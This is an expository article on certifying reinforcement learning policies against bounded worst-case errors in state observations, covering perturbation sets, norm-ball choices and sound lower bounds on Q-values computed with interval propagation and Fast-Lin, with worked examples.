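# Certifying reinforcement learning policies against the worst-case state observation

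## What a worst-case certificate says about a policy

Certifying a reinforcement learning policy against the worst case means proving a limit on how badly it can perform when its sensor readings may be wrong by up to a stated amount. The error may come from sensor noise or deliberate tampering, and the methods treat both the same way because they consider only the worst error within that amount. They typically take a trained neural network, consider every situation consistent with the current reading, and compute a bound on the outcome in the least favourable one. Some methods then use the bound to choose an action, while others leave the policy's behaviour unchanged and report the bound as a guarantee.

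### Policies, returns and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns behaviour by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Many definitions discount later rewards, giving them less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1.

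Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. The robot moves at a constant one metre per second. At each step it chooses one of 11 heading changes, ranging from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise.

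The Q-value Q(s, a) of an action a in a state s is the expected future reward from taking a now and acting optimally from the next step on. For the robot, a heading that leads straight into the pedestrian has a Q-value near −0.25, and one with a clear run to the goal has a Q-value near 1 (discounting pulls both towards zero). These values aren't known in advance, so a deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates them. It is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one number for each available action. The usual policy is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest number. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) warn in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the 2019 work, that they use "Q-value" to mean the network's approximation. A proof about the network's output therefore applies to actual rewards only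 as far as the estimate is right.

### The true state and the reading

The true state is the actual condition of the environment at one moment, which for the robot includes the pedestrian's real position. The robot receives an observation, which is the true state plus a perturbation. In the pedestrian simulation, the perturbation affects only the pedestrian's measured position, so the robot observes its own goal without error.

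The outcome of the robot's action depends on the true state. If the robot steers into a space that looks empty in its observation, but the pedestrian is standing there, they collide. Zhang, Chen and colleagues based their formal model on this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In their model, an adversary alters what the agent observes, while the environment moves on from the unaltered state. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position and drives into a wall because the position is slightly off.

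A certificate must assume some limit on the observation error, because a reading that could go with any state would carry no information. This limit is called the radius, written ε. The perturbation set contains every state that could be the true one, given the observation and the radius. If the robot's sensor misplaces the pedestrian by at most half a metre along each axis, the perturbation set is a square one metre wide, centred on the reading. Zhang and colleagues instead define the set as the readings that an adversary may show in a given true state. The two definitions are equivalent when ε is a maximum distance, since the reading lies within ε of the true state exactly when the true state lies within ε of the reading.

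A worst-case certificate involves no probabilities. The standard model of an agent with imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), assigns a probability to each possible reading. That suits noise with known statistics, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot describe an opponent who always picks the most damaging error.

### Two worst cases

"Worst case" can refer to two different calculations here, which are easy to confuse. The table below gives invented Q-values for three of the robot's actions, with the pedestrian at three positions. His observed position is half a metre to the left of the robot's path, and the radius is half a metre, so he could be anywhere from the path to one metre left of it.

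| Action | Pedestrian on the path | Half a metre left (the reading) | One metre left | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Go straight | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Turn right | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Suppose the pedestrian is on the path, and an attacker knows this and knows the policy. The attacker looks for a reading within the limit that makes the greedy policy take the worst action in the true state. That action is going straight, and the half-metre reading makes it look like the best one, so this reading is the worst-case observation. In symbols, it is an observation o within ε of the true state s₀ such that the action with the highest Q(o, a) is the action with the lowest Q(s₀, a). If no such observation exists, the attacker can only cause a less harmful mistake.

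Unlike the attacker, the defender has only the reading and doesn't know the true state. Because the reading has already arrived, the defender has to consider which true states could have produced it, rather than which reading an attacker would prefer to send. For each action, the defender can compute the lowest Q(s, a) over all states s in the perturbation set. The state where that minimum occurs is the worst-case state for that action, and it differs between actions. Going straight is worst when the pedestrian is on the path, and turning left is worst when he is a metre to the side. The last column lists the three minima. A defender who picks the action with the highest minimum turns right, whereas the greedy policy goes straight.

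Everett and colleagues give both calculations, but they use the attacker's only to test their defence. The defence itself uses the minimum over possible true states. It works whether or not an attacker exists, because a faulty sensor that produces the same reading leaves the defender with the same set of possible states.

### From attacks to a certified defence

Concern about misled policies dates from January 2017, when Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, showed that small deliberate changes to the input can mislead DQNs, and that changes crafted against one network also work against others. A month later Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked fully trained policies as they played Atari games. In one of their Pong examples, the attack adds a fake ball below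 the real one, and the paddle misses the real ball. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently found that very small changes were enough to mislead a policy.

Researchers first responded with empirical defences, mostly by training agents on attacked observations, and others then designed stronger attacks against those defences. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) give ending this cycle as a reason to seek proofs. In October 2019, Lütjens and colleagues used a proof technique already developed for image classifiers to choose a robot's action, in what they describe as the first formulation of robustness certification for deep reinforcement learning.

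Adapting certification from image classifiers to policies took more than new terminology. For a classifier, certification checks whether any small change to an image could change its label. If one could, or if the method can't rule it out, the method attaches a warning to the label, and someone can inspect the image or discard it. Everett and colleagues point out that most of the classification papers never discuss what to do after the warning. An agent has to act at every step, and the simulated robot cannot even stand still, so knowing that "go straight" is a fragile decision is of little use without knowing whether turning is any better.

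A robot's mistakes also differ in severity. An unnecessary detour is a far smaller error than a collision, whereas the usual scoring of classifiers treats all wrong labels alike. The Q-value reflects these differences. Unlike a wrong label, which has no effect on the next picture, a wrong turn changes where the robot is, what it observes next and which actions are still safe. The Q-value partly accounts for this because it includes expected future reward, and Everett and colleagues call its use a first step towards handling such feedback. However, its definition assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, which an agent may not manage if its later readings are also wrong.

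### Three questions about the same set

Researchers have asked three different things about a perturbation set, and the word "certified" appears in connection with all of them.

An action certificate proves that a policy takes the same action on a perturbed state as on the clean one. Wu and colleagues define the robustness of a single action as the largest perturbation magnitude, or radius, up to which this provably holds. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer and colleagues, November 2019) combined DQNs with provably robust training, an approach that Zhang and colleagues describe as treating the network's actions like class labels. An action certificate doesn't measure how good the action is. A policy that goes straight whatever it observes would have a certificate with an unlimited radius, even though it would hit any pedestrian in its path. Lütjens and colleagues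 similarly object that concurrent work, which trains agents not to change their actions, does not guarantee the best action under a worst-case perturbation.

The calculation in the last column of the table above finds the action with the best worst case, and it always returns an action. It also gives a lower bound on that action's estimated value, and Everett and colleagues add a limit on how much better the best action for the unknown true state could have been. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object that such a guarantee applies to the network's approximation of the Q-value at each step and does not bound the true reward. Everett and colleagues largely concede this, since they assume that training has found the optimal Q-values but say that in reality it will not have done so exactly.

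A return certificate is a lower bound on the return of an episode under every allowed sequence of perturbations. Action certificates can provide one indirectly, because if the action provably stays the same at every step, so does the return. But as Kumar and colleagues note, this argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate, since a single changed action may lead to entirely different states. They instead bound the expected return directly and let individual actions change. This makes sense in Pong, where the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is travelling away from it.

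| Question | What the answer guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action stay the same? | One action for every reading within the radius, good or bad | The error at this step stays within the radius |
| Which action has the best worst case? | A floor under the network's value for the chosen action, wherever in the set the true state lies | The true state lies in the set; for the floor to apply to actual reward, the network's Q-values must also be accurate |
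| How low can the return fall? | A floor under the return, or under its expected value, for the whole episode | The errors stay within the limit at every step, or within a total for the episode; the policy runs in the environment that the bound describes |

The bottom row contains two kinds of limit, so the same numerical radius means different things in the two papers. Wu and colleagues allow a perturbation of size ε at every step, whereas Kumar and colleagues give the adversary one budget for the whole episode, which it can spread evenly or use all at once.

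One can also reverse each question by fixing the acceptable damage and computing the largest tolerable error. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for a policy's value, looking for the largest deviation in the sensor model that keeps the value above a threshold. A certified lower bound can also apply to measures other than the average return. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) certify a risk-averse measure that gives bad episodes extra weight.

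### Verified, certified, sound and complete

Terminology varies across this literature. The most careful definitions are in the appendix to Everett and colleagues' paper, where a network is *verified robust* at a given input if no perturbation in a known set can change its decision. A verification algorithm is *complete* if it correctly labels every case as robust or non-robust. It is *sound* if every answer it gives is true, though it may sometimes return no answer. Practical algorithms often simplify the network to save time, and they tend to remain sound but lose completeness as a result.

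In the same appendix, a *certificate* is information that lets an algorithm quantify the quality of its solution, and an algorithm that supplies one is called *certified* or *certifiable*. Verification therefore gives a yes-or-no answer about a decision, while a certificate gives a proven bound on how bad the outcome can be.

A bound is sound if it is never more optimistic than the truth. Turning right in the example has a true worst case of 0.6, so a computed lower bound of 0.4 is sound but loose, and a bound of 0.59 is sound and *tight*. A bound of 0.65 is unsound and can't serve as a guarantee, even though it is closer to the truth than 0.4.

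Older and related papers use these terms differently. In 2019 Lütjens and colleagues reserved "verification" for slow, exact computation and "certification" for fast, approximate bounds. Wu and colleagues estimate some of their certified quantities from random samples, so those certificates hold only at a chosen confidence level.

A certified action may not be the best one for the true state. Some robot-perception software is labelled "certifiably correct", and in that setting the best answer exists and enough computing time would find it. Everett and colleagues don't claim this for their method. When a sensor reading fits a pedestrian on the path and a pedestrian a metre away equally well, no amount of computation can determine which action is best for the true state.

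## Choosing the set of states to guard against

Every worst-case guarantee depends on the true state lying inside the perturbation set, and the later computation doesn't check that it does. If a sensor can misplace a pedestrian by a metre and the set allows for only half a metre, the bounds on the network's output are still correct for the states in the set, but the set may not include the pedestrian's true position. The set has to be based on knowledge of the sensor or the attacker.

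### Norm balls and vector radii

Most work defines the set with a norm, which measures the size of an error in several inputs as a single number. For an error with components x₁ to xₙ, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The general formula is ‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. The set contains all states within ε of the reading and is called a "ball", even when it isn't round.

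The ℓ∞ ball of radius half a metre around the pedestrian's observed position is the one-metre square from the earlier example. It suits a sensor that can reach its maximum error on both axes at once, which would put him 0.71 metres from the reading. The ℓ₂ ball is a circle and suits a sensor with a limit on the distance between the reading and the true position. The ℓ₁ ball is a diamond and suits an attacker who has a fixed amount of error to divide between the inputs. At equal radius the diamond fits inside the circle and the circle inside the square, so a guarantee for the square covers all three. The difference between the shapes grows with the number of inputs. For example, the Pong agent of Kumar and colleagues receives images of 84 by 84 pixels, so changing every pixel by ε produces an ℓ₂ error of 84ε.

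A single radius works for images because all pixels share a scale. A robot's inputs may mix positions, angles and torques, so Everett and colleagues give each input its own radius, in a vector ε = (ε₁, …, εₙ). They divide the error xᵢ in each input by its radius εᵢ and require the norm of the resulting vector to be at most 1. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means |xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input. An input the agent knows exactly, such as the robot's own goal, gets a radius of zero, so its true value must equal its reading (the formal definition uses a limit to avoid dividing by zero).

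In Everett and colleagues' other control task, cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They used one radius for all four quantities it observes, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A radius of 0.1 allows an error of ten centimetres in the position and 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, in the angle, in a task that counts the pole as fallen beyond 12 degrees. If a real sensor measured the angle to within half a degree, the pole could not be at most of the angles in that set.

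Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, measured how much the effect of an error can vary between inputs. They added a constant to one input at a time of a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 inputs. Without any error the average return was about 3,548. An offset of 0.2 in the torso's height cut it to 2,169, while the same offset in the torso's angle left it at 3,576. An offset of 0.4 did the most damage when added to the torso's angular velocity, cutting the return to 415. These results show where a wrong radius would do the most harm, but the right radius for each input depends on how accurate its sensor is.

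Rescaling the inputs doesn't supply that information either. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robust agents, can scale noise to each input's usual spread. This removes the dependence on units, but an input can vary widely even when the sensor measures it accurately.

### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so a set certain to contain the true state would have to be infinite. Everett and colleagues suggest taking the standard deviation from the sensor's datasheet and setting the radius to twice that value, to account for the worst case with 95% confidence.

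That confidence applies to one reading of one input. A cartpole episode has four inputs and up to 200 steps. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that every reading stays within two standard deviations falls quickly:

| Readings to cover | Probability at two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One input, one step | 0.954 | 1.96 |
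| Four inputs, one step | 0.83 | 2.49 |
| One input, 200 steps | 0.00009 | 3.66 |
| Four inputs, 200 steps | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.00 |

With a radius of two standard deviations, about nine of the 200 readings of a single input fall outside the interval on average. A reading outside the interval doesn't necessarily cause a failure, but the guarantee doesn't apply at that step, and a bound on the whole episode requires all 800 readings to be inside. Increasing the radius from two to four standard deviations makes the volume of the four-dimensional box 16 times as large. The probability of containing the true state also depends on the shape of the set. The table describes an ℓ∞ box, but for an ℓ₂ ball with a radius of two standard deviations in four inputs, the probability is only 0.59.

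Real errors are often dependent. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, and this rule, the union bound, also gives about four standard deviations for 800 readings without assuming independence. It can be far too cautious, as *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out for bounds that combine many time steps in this way. For example, if a sensor's only error is an offset that stays fixed for the whole episode, two standard deviations cover all 200 of its readings with a probability of 0.95 and miss all of them in the remaining episodes.

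Conformal prediction does not require a model of how errors within a run depend on one another. The designer records test runs in which the true state is known, reduces each run to one score, such as its largest error, and takes a high percentile of the scores as the radius. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this method to get a radius that, with a chosen probability, bounds the error at every sampling time of a new run. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For 95% confidence, the standard formula needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest score. An attacker who appears only after the test runs breaks the exchangeability assumption. The defence itself could also break it if its cautious actions lead the robot to places where the sensor performs differently.

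Sensor error also varies across the state space. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the space into regions and computes a separate error bound for each, using the largest error on each stretch of a run inside that region. This gives smaller sets where the sensor is more accurate. But a defender who has only a reading doesn't know which region the true state is in, so a ball around the reading could miss the true state if its radius is the bound for the reading's region. To avoid this, the set should contain every state s whose distance from the reading is within the bound for the region containing s.

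### A limit per step or a budget per episode

Kumar and colleagues limit the total error over an episode of T steps by requiring √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_T‖²) ≤ B, where x_t is the error at step t and B is the budget. If each step instead has an ℓ₂ limit of e, the total can reach e√T. The same square root appears in the work of Wu and colleagues, who limit each step to ε and subtract an amount proportional to ε√H from the return for an episode of H steps.

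The conversion works in only one direction. A limit of 0.1 on each of 200 steps gives a total of 1.41, so a guarantee for a budget of 1.41 covers every sequence that obeys the limit. It also covers an attacker who leaves 199 readings alone and shifts one by 1.41, which would break the per-step limit. A per-step limit would have to be 1.41 to include that attacker, and 200 errors of that size give a total of 20.

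Kumar and colleagues built their test attacker to exploit this freedom. It alters a reading only if the resulting action would lower the network's value by more than a threshold, which saves the budget for moments such as the ball nearing the paddle. A budget suits an opponent for whom every change has a downside, perhaps a risk of detection. It suits sensor noise less well, because the total noise grows with the length of the episode. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of σ, the total over 800 cartpole readings is typically about 28σ.

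If an agent reads several recent frames at once, there is also a choice about how often the attacker can alter each frame. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame once, when it arrives, and the altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. One of their cartpole agents reads five frames of four numbers each, so 20 numbers enter the network at each step, but only the newest four carry a new error.

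### The assumed radius and the actual one

Everett and colleagues distinguish the radius that the defender assumes from the radius that the attacker uses. They treat the two as equal in their guarantees. The guarantees also hold if the defender's radius is larger than the attacker's, because the set still contains the true state, but not if it is smaller.

In practice, one can ignore the attacker's radius, try several radii to guard against, and keep the one with the highest average reward. In the paper's experiments, the best radius was close to the attacker's radius under attack and below the noise limit under uniform noise. The paper explains that its attacker always picks a reading on the edge of the ball, whereas most random noise falls inside it.

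A radius tuned this way is an ordinary setting, like a learning rate. Suppose uniform noise shifts the pedestrian's position by up to half a metre along each axis, and tuning gives a radius of 0.1 metres. The assumed square then contains his true position in only one reading out of 25. The robot may well collect more reward than it would with the full radius, but in the other 24 readings the computed floor doesn't apply to its actual situation. Everett and colleagues leave open how to tune the radius during operation without losing the guarantee.

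Chen and colleagues derive the radii from a tolerated loss of return instead. For each state and each input, their method looks for the largest errors that keep the worst-case loss below a chosen value β. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they use an approximation. They tested 48 combinations of task, training method and β against four attacks, and the worst observed loss stayed within β in 77% of them. β is a more meaningful setting than a fixed radius because the same radius can lead to very different losses. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a uniform radius of 0.1 reduced an ordinary policy's discounted return by up to 254 points, but reduced that of a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method by only 1.4. Chen and colleagues intend their sets for evaluation, however, and a defender can't simply adopt them, because the method shrinks the radius where the policy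 is fragile even though the sensors are no more accurate there.

### Errors that no ball describes well

For some attacks, the set of possible true states is simple but isn't a norm ball. In Everett and colleagues' Pong experiment, the attacker moves the ball's image down by up to ε pixels. The true ball is therefore 0 to ε pixels above its observed position, and the defender can check all ε + 1 images. An ℓ∞ ball would be a poor substitute because moving a bright Pong ball changes a few pixels by almost their full range, and a radius large enough to cover that change would let every other pixel change just as much.

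Occlusion is harder to guard against because the clear image lies far outside any small ball around the blocked one. *Recovering the View* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, places a thin box between the camera and the target and accepts the placement if at most two of the target's pixels remain visible. If the agent receives positions rather than images, there may be no reading to centre a ball on. A suitable set would contain every position that the box could hide. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that most earlier studies either assume that noisy readings keep arriving or test synthetic noise without lasting outages.

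A ball can contain the error from a sensor delay if the object's speed has a limit. A pedestrian who walks at one metre per second is at most half a metre from where a sensor with a half-second lag shows him. *Alpha* (2026), which injects faults into robot arms controlled by language models, introduced a half-second lag while a block was settling onto a table. The block's reported position was wrong by 2.5 centimetres, but all 15 attempts to grasp it succeeded because the gripper tolerated errors of about 3.5 centimetres. A faster object would require a larger radius for the same lag.

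For errors that drift slowly, a ball at each step remains sound but includes error sequences that a drifting sensor would not produce, such as a reading half a metre too far left at one step and half a metre too far right at the next. *TCRL* (2026) also limits how much the error may change between consecutive steps, which excludes such jumps.

An attack can also change what an image depicts. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to produce realistic false observations that exceed the usual norm limits. These observations sharply reduced the agents' rewards in several environments, and a guarantee that covers only small pixel changes does not apply to them.

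In all these cases the observation is late, missing or wrong. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the environment instead and left the observation correct. Their agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Before the game starts, an attacker can make up to three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Distance is the number of changes, and normal play could have produced each altered kitchen. The table gives average scores in Cross, one of the six kitchens, for agents trained by self-play, in which one policy controls both cooks.

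| Training | Unchanged kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| RADIAL, which trains against norm-bounded errors | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Wang and Liu's method, which also trains in altered kitchens | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 |

RADIAL did better than extra training against the chosen changes in five of the six kitchens, but it scored far below Wang and Liu's method in all six. Wang and Liu conclude that defences for norm-bounded errors are unsuitable here, although RADIAL was the only such defence they tested, and they tested only in this two-dimensional game. Still, RADIAL's failure has a general cause, which is that the agent learned poor behaviour for kitchens it rarely or never saw in training. The agent sees the kitchen exactly as it is, so even a perturbation set of radius zero contains the true state,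 and a correct bound on the network's output over that set would still hold.

Everett and colleagues tried using a ball against a problem of this kind. They added pedestrians who deliberately steer into the robot, gave the robot perfect readings, and had it act as if the pedestrians' positions were uncertain. The robot kept a larger distance and collided less often. This is useful evidence about the robot's behaviour, but it isn't a guarantee against hostile pedestrians, because the network learned its Q-values among pedestrians who weren't trying to hit anyone.

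### Signs that the set is too small or too large

The most direct way to check whether the set is large enough is to record the true state in test runs, using a better sensor or a simulator, and count how often the set contains it. If the set is meant to contain the true state throughout 95% of episodes but does so in only 60%, it is too small, even if the rewards are high. When the true state isn't available, a weaker sign that the assumed radius is too small is that collisions continue under errors of the expected size but become rarer as the radius grows.

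Excessive caution when readings are perfect suggests that the assumed radius is too large. At a radius of 2.0, Everett and colleagues' robot ran away from a pedestrian whose position it observed without error, and it did not reach its goal. The certificate can also become uninformative. Rewards in that simulation lie between −0.25 and 1, so a proof that the chosen action is at most 1.25 worse than the best one would hold for any action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how perturbations that are too strong during training can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce no meaningful robustness.

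A robot may also run away when the set is the right size, if the computed bounds on the network's output are too pessimistic. Evaluating the network at many states sampled from the set helps to distinguish this problem from an oversized set. If the lowest sampled value is far above the computed lower bound, the bound may be too pessimistic, in which case shrinking the radius would remove protection the robot needs.

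## Computing the lowest value an action could have

A perturbation set usually contains infinitely many states, so a program that samples them may miss the one with the lowest Q-value. The sampled minimum can then be too high, which makes the action look safer than it is. Bounding methods instead use the network's weights to compute a number that is provably no higher than the true minimum.

Each unit in a hidden layer of a Q-network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes only weighted sums, one for each action. A weighted sum is easy to minimise over a ball, but the ReLUs make the full network hard to minimise, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat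 the ReLUs.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a robot can go or wait, and its network has a single input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x). The two outputs are:

Q(go) = h₁ − h₂ + 1

Q(wait) = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

The robot observes x = 0.5 and the radius is 1, so the true state lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Since h₁ bends only at x = 0 and h₂ only at x = 1, both Q-values are linear between consecutive points in the list −0.5, 0, 1, 1.5. A linear piece has its lowest value at one of its ends, so these four states are enough to find the true minima. The table also includes the observed state, x = 0.5.

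| x | h₁ | h₂ | Q(go) | Q(wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (the reading) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The true minima are −0.5 for going and 0.6 for waiting, so a robot that compares minima waits, while a greedy robot goes. Checking only the two ends of the interval would have missed the minimum for waiting, because Q(wait) is 1.1 at both ends.

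### Interval propagation

The simplest sound method computes a range of possible values for each unit, working from the input to the output. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each range where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. The highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the resulting range with 0.

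In the example, x and 1 − x both range from −0.5 to 1.5, so h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 1.5. The lower bound for going is 0 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which is exact. The lower bound for waiting is 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is 1 below the true minimum. Reaching −0.4 would require both hidden units to output 0 at once, but h₁ is 0 only when x is at most 0, and h₂ is 0 only when x is at least 1. The method misses this because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores that both units depend on the same x. In a deep network, the resulting error can build up from layer to layer. The method takes only about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

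### Linear limits on an undecided unit

The method can get a better bound by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For a ReLU, it first needs a range [l, u] that contains the unit's input z for every state in the set. If l is positive, the unit is active and always outputs z. If u is negative, it is inactive and always outputs 0. The ReLU is linear over the range in both cases, so the method doesn't need to approximate it. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, because some states may turn it on and others may turn it off.

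Everett and colleagues adapted a method called Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lin encloses an undecided unit between two parallel lines. Over the range [l, u], the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The straight line joining the two ends lies on or above this graph, and its slope is u/(u − l). Moving the line down until it passes through the origin gives the lower limit:

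u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The lower limit is valid because its slope is between 0 and 1, so the line stays at or below z for positive z and below 0 for negative z. The vertical distance between the lines, −ul/(u − l), is the largest error this step can introduce in the unit's output.

Both hidden units in the example are undecided, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the distance between the lines is 0.375:

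0.75x ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75x + 0.375

0.75(1 − x) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.75(1 − x) + 0.375

A lower bound on Q(go) uses the lower limit for h₁ and the upper limit for h₂, because h₂ has a negative weight. Substituting them gives Q(go) ≥ 1.5x − 0.125. This bound is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals −0.875. For Q(wait), both weights are positive, so both lower limits apply. The two terms in x cancel, leaving Q(wait) ≥ 0.35.

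The linear bound is therefore much better than the interval bound for waiting (0.35 against −0.4) but worse for going (−0.875 against −0.5). *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) describes Fast-Lin's bounds as tighter than interval bounds, which is often but not always true, as this example shows. At x = −0.5 the lower line allows h₁ to be −0.375, which no ReLU can output, and this accounts for the whole difference between −0.875 and −0.5. Both bounds are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the higher one for each action.

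The two methods also give loose bounds for different reasons. If the radius were 0.4, x would lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and both units would be active. Fast-Lin would then give the exact minima, 0.2 for going and 0.6 for waiting. With no undecided units, interval propagation would still give −0.2 for waiting, because it ignores the fact that the units share an input. The linear bound is exact whenever no unit is undecided for the current reading, and Everett and colleagues point out that an agent can check this during operation.

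### The backward recursion

In a deeper network, the same substitution proceeds layer by layer from the output back to the input. Layer k computes zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where Wₖ holds the weights and bₖ the biases, and hₖ = ReLU(zₖ). The input h₀ is the state s, and the last layer's zₘ contains the Q-values.

For a given action, the row vector Aₖ records how strongly the bound depends on each entry of zₖ. It starts at the output as Aₘ, which has a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Multiplying by Wₘ gives a coefficient for each unit in the layer below. If a unit's coefficient is positive, the method substitutes the unit's lower limit, and if it is negative, the upper limit. Both limits have the same slope, so the choice affects only the constant term. Repeating this for each layer gives

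Aₖ₋₁ = Aₖ Wₖ Dₖ₋₁

where Dₖ₋₁ is a diagonal matrix of slopes: 1 for an active unit, 0 for an inactive one and u/(u − l) for an undecided one. At the input there is no ReLU, so D₀ leaves everything unchanged. The result is a lower bound for any single state s in the set:

Q(s, a) ≥ A₀s + Γ, with Γ = Σ Aₖ(bₖ − Hₖ) summed over k = 1 to m

The vector Hₖ contains the constants from the upper limits. Its entry is l for an undecided unit with a negative coefficient and 0 for every other unit, including the outputs.

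For going, A₁ = (0.75, −0.75), b₁ = (0, 1) and H₁ = (0, −0.5). The weights from x to the hidden units are 1 and −1, so A₀ = 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The constant is Γ = 1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0.75 × 1.5 = −0.125, which gives the same line as before. For waiting, A₀ = 0 and Γ = 0.35.

The slopes in the recursion depend on the range of each hidden unit, so the ranges must be computed first. In the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the perturbation set. For later layers, Fast-Lin runs the recursion again with each hidden unit in place of the output. With m layers of n units, this takes on the order of m²n³ multiplications, compared with mn² for evaluating the network once. Interval propagation finds the ranges with less computation, but it usually makes them wider and leaves more units undecided.

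*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* gives computing speed as the reason for using parallel lines. In the same year, Wong and Kolter published a method that starts from the dual of a linear program. The two methods are the same for one choice of the dual's variables.

### Minimising over the ball

The bound A₀s + Γ is linear in s, so its minimum over the perturbation set has a formula. Everett and colleagues derive it for a separate radius on each input. Let o be the observation and ε the vector of radii. Every state in the set has the form s = o + y ⊙ ε, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and y is a vector with ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1. Substituting this gives

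A₀s + Γ = A₀o + Γ + (ε ⊙ A₀) · y

and only the last term depends on y. Its minimum over the unit ball is −‖ε ⊙ A₀‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ_q norm is called the dual of the ℓₚ norm because it is defined as the largest value of v · y over all y with ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1, and the minimum is the negative of that. The lower bound for the action is therefore

Q_l(o, a) = A₀o + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ A₀‖_q

The three common balls show why the dual norm appears. In a box (p = ∞), every input can reach its worst value at once, so the penalties add up and the dual is the ℓ₁ norm. In a diamond (p = 1), the worst case spends the whole error budget on the input where it does the most damage, so the penalty is the largest entry in absolute value, which is the ℓ∞ norm. For p = 2, the dual is also the ℓ₂ norm.

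Suppose the bound changes by 0.4 per metre of the pedestrian's position along one axis and by −0.3 per metre along the other, and both radii are 0.5 metres. The entries of ε ⊙ A₀ are 0.2 and −0.15, so the formula subtracts 0.35 for a square, 0.25 for a circle and 0.2 for a diamond. If the sensor is more accurate on the second axis, with a radius of 0.1 metres, the square becomes a rectangle and the penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.23. An input with a radius of zero adds no penalty. A single radius for all inputs would have to be large enough for the least accurate sensor.

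For the two-unit network, the formula gives 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 − 1.5 = −0.875 for going and 0.35 for waiting, as before. Swapping the upper and lower limits and adding the penalty gives upper bounds on the Q-values of 2.875 for going and 1.1 for waiting. The true maxima are 2.5 and 1.1.

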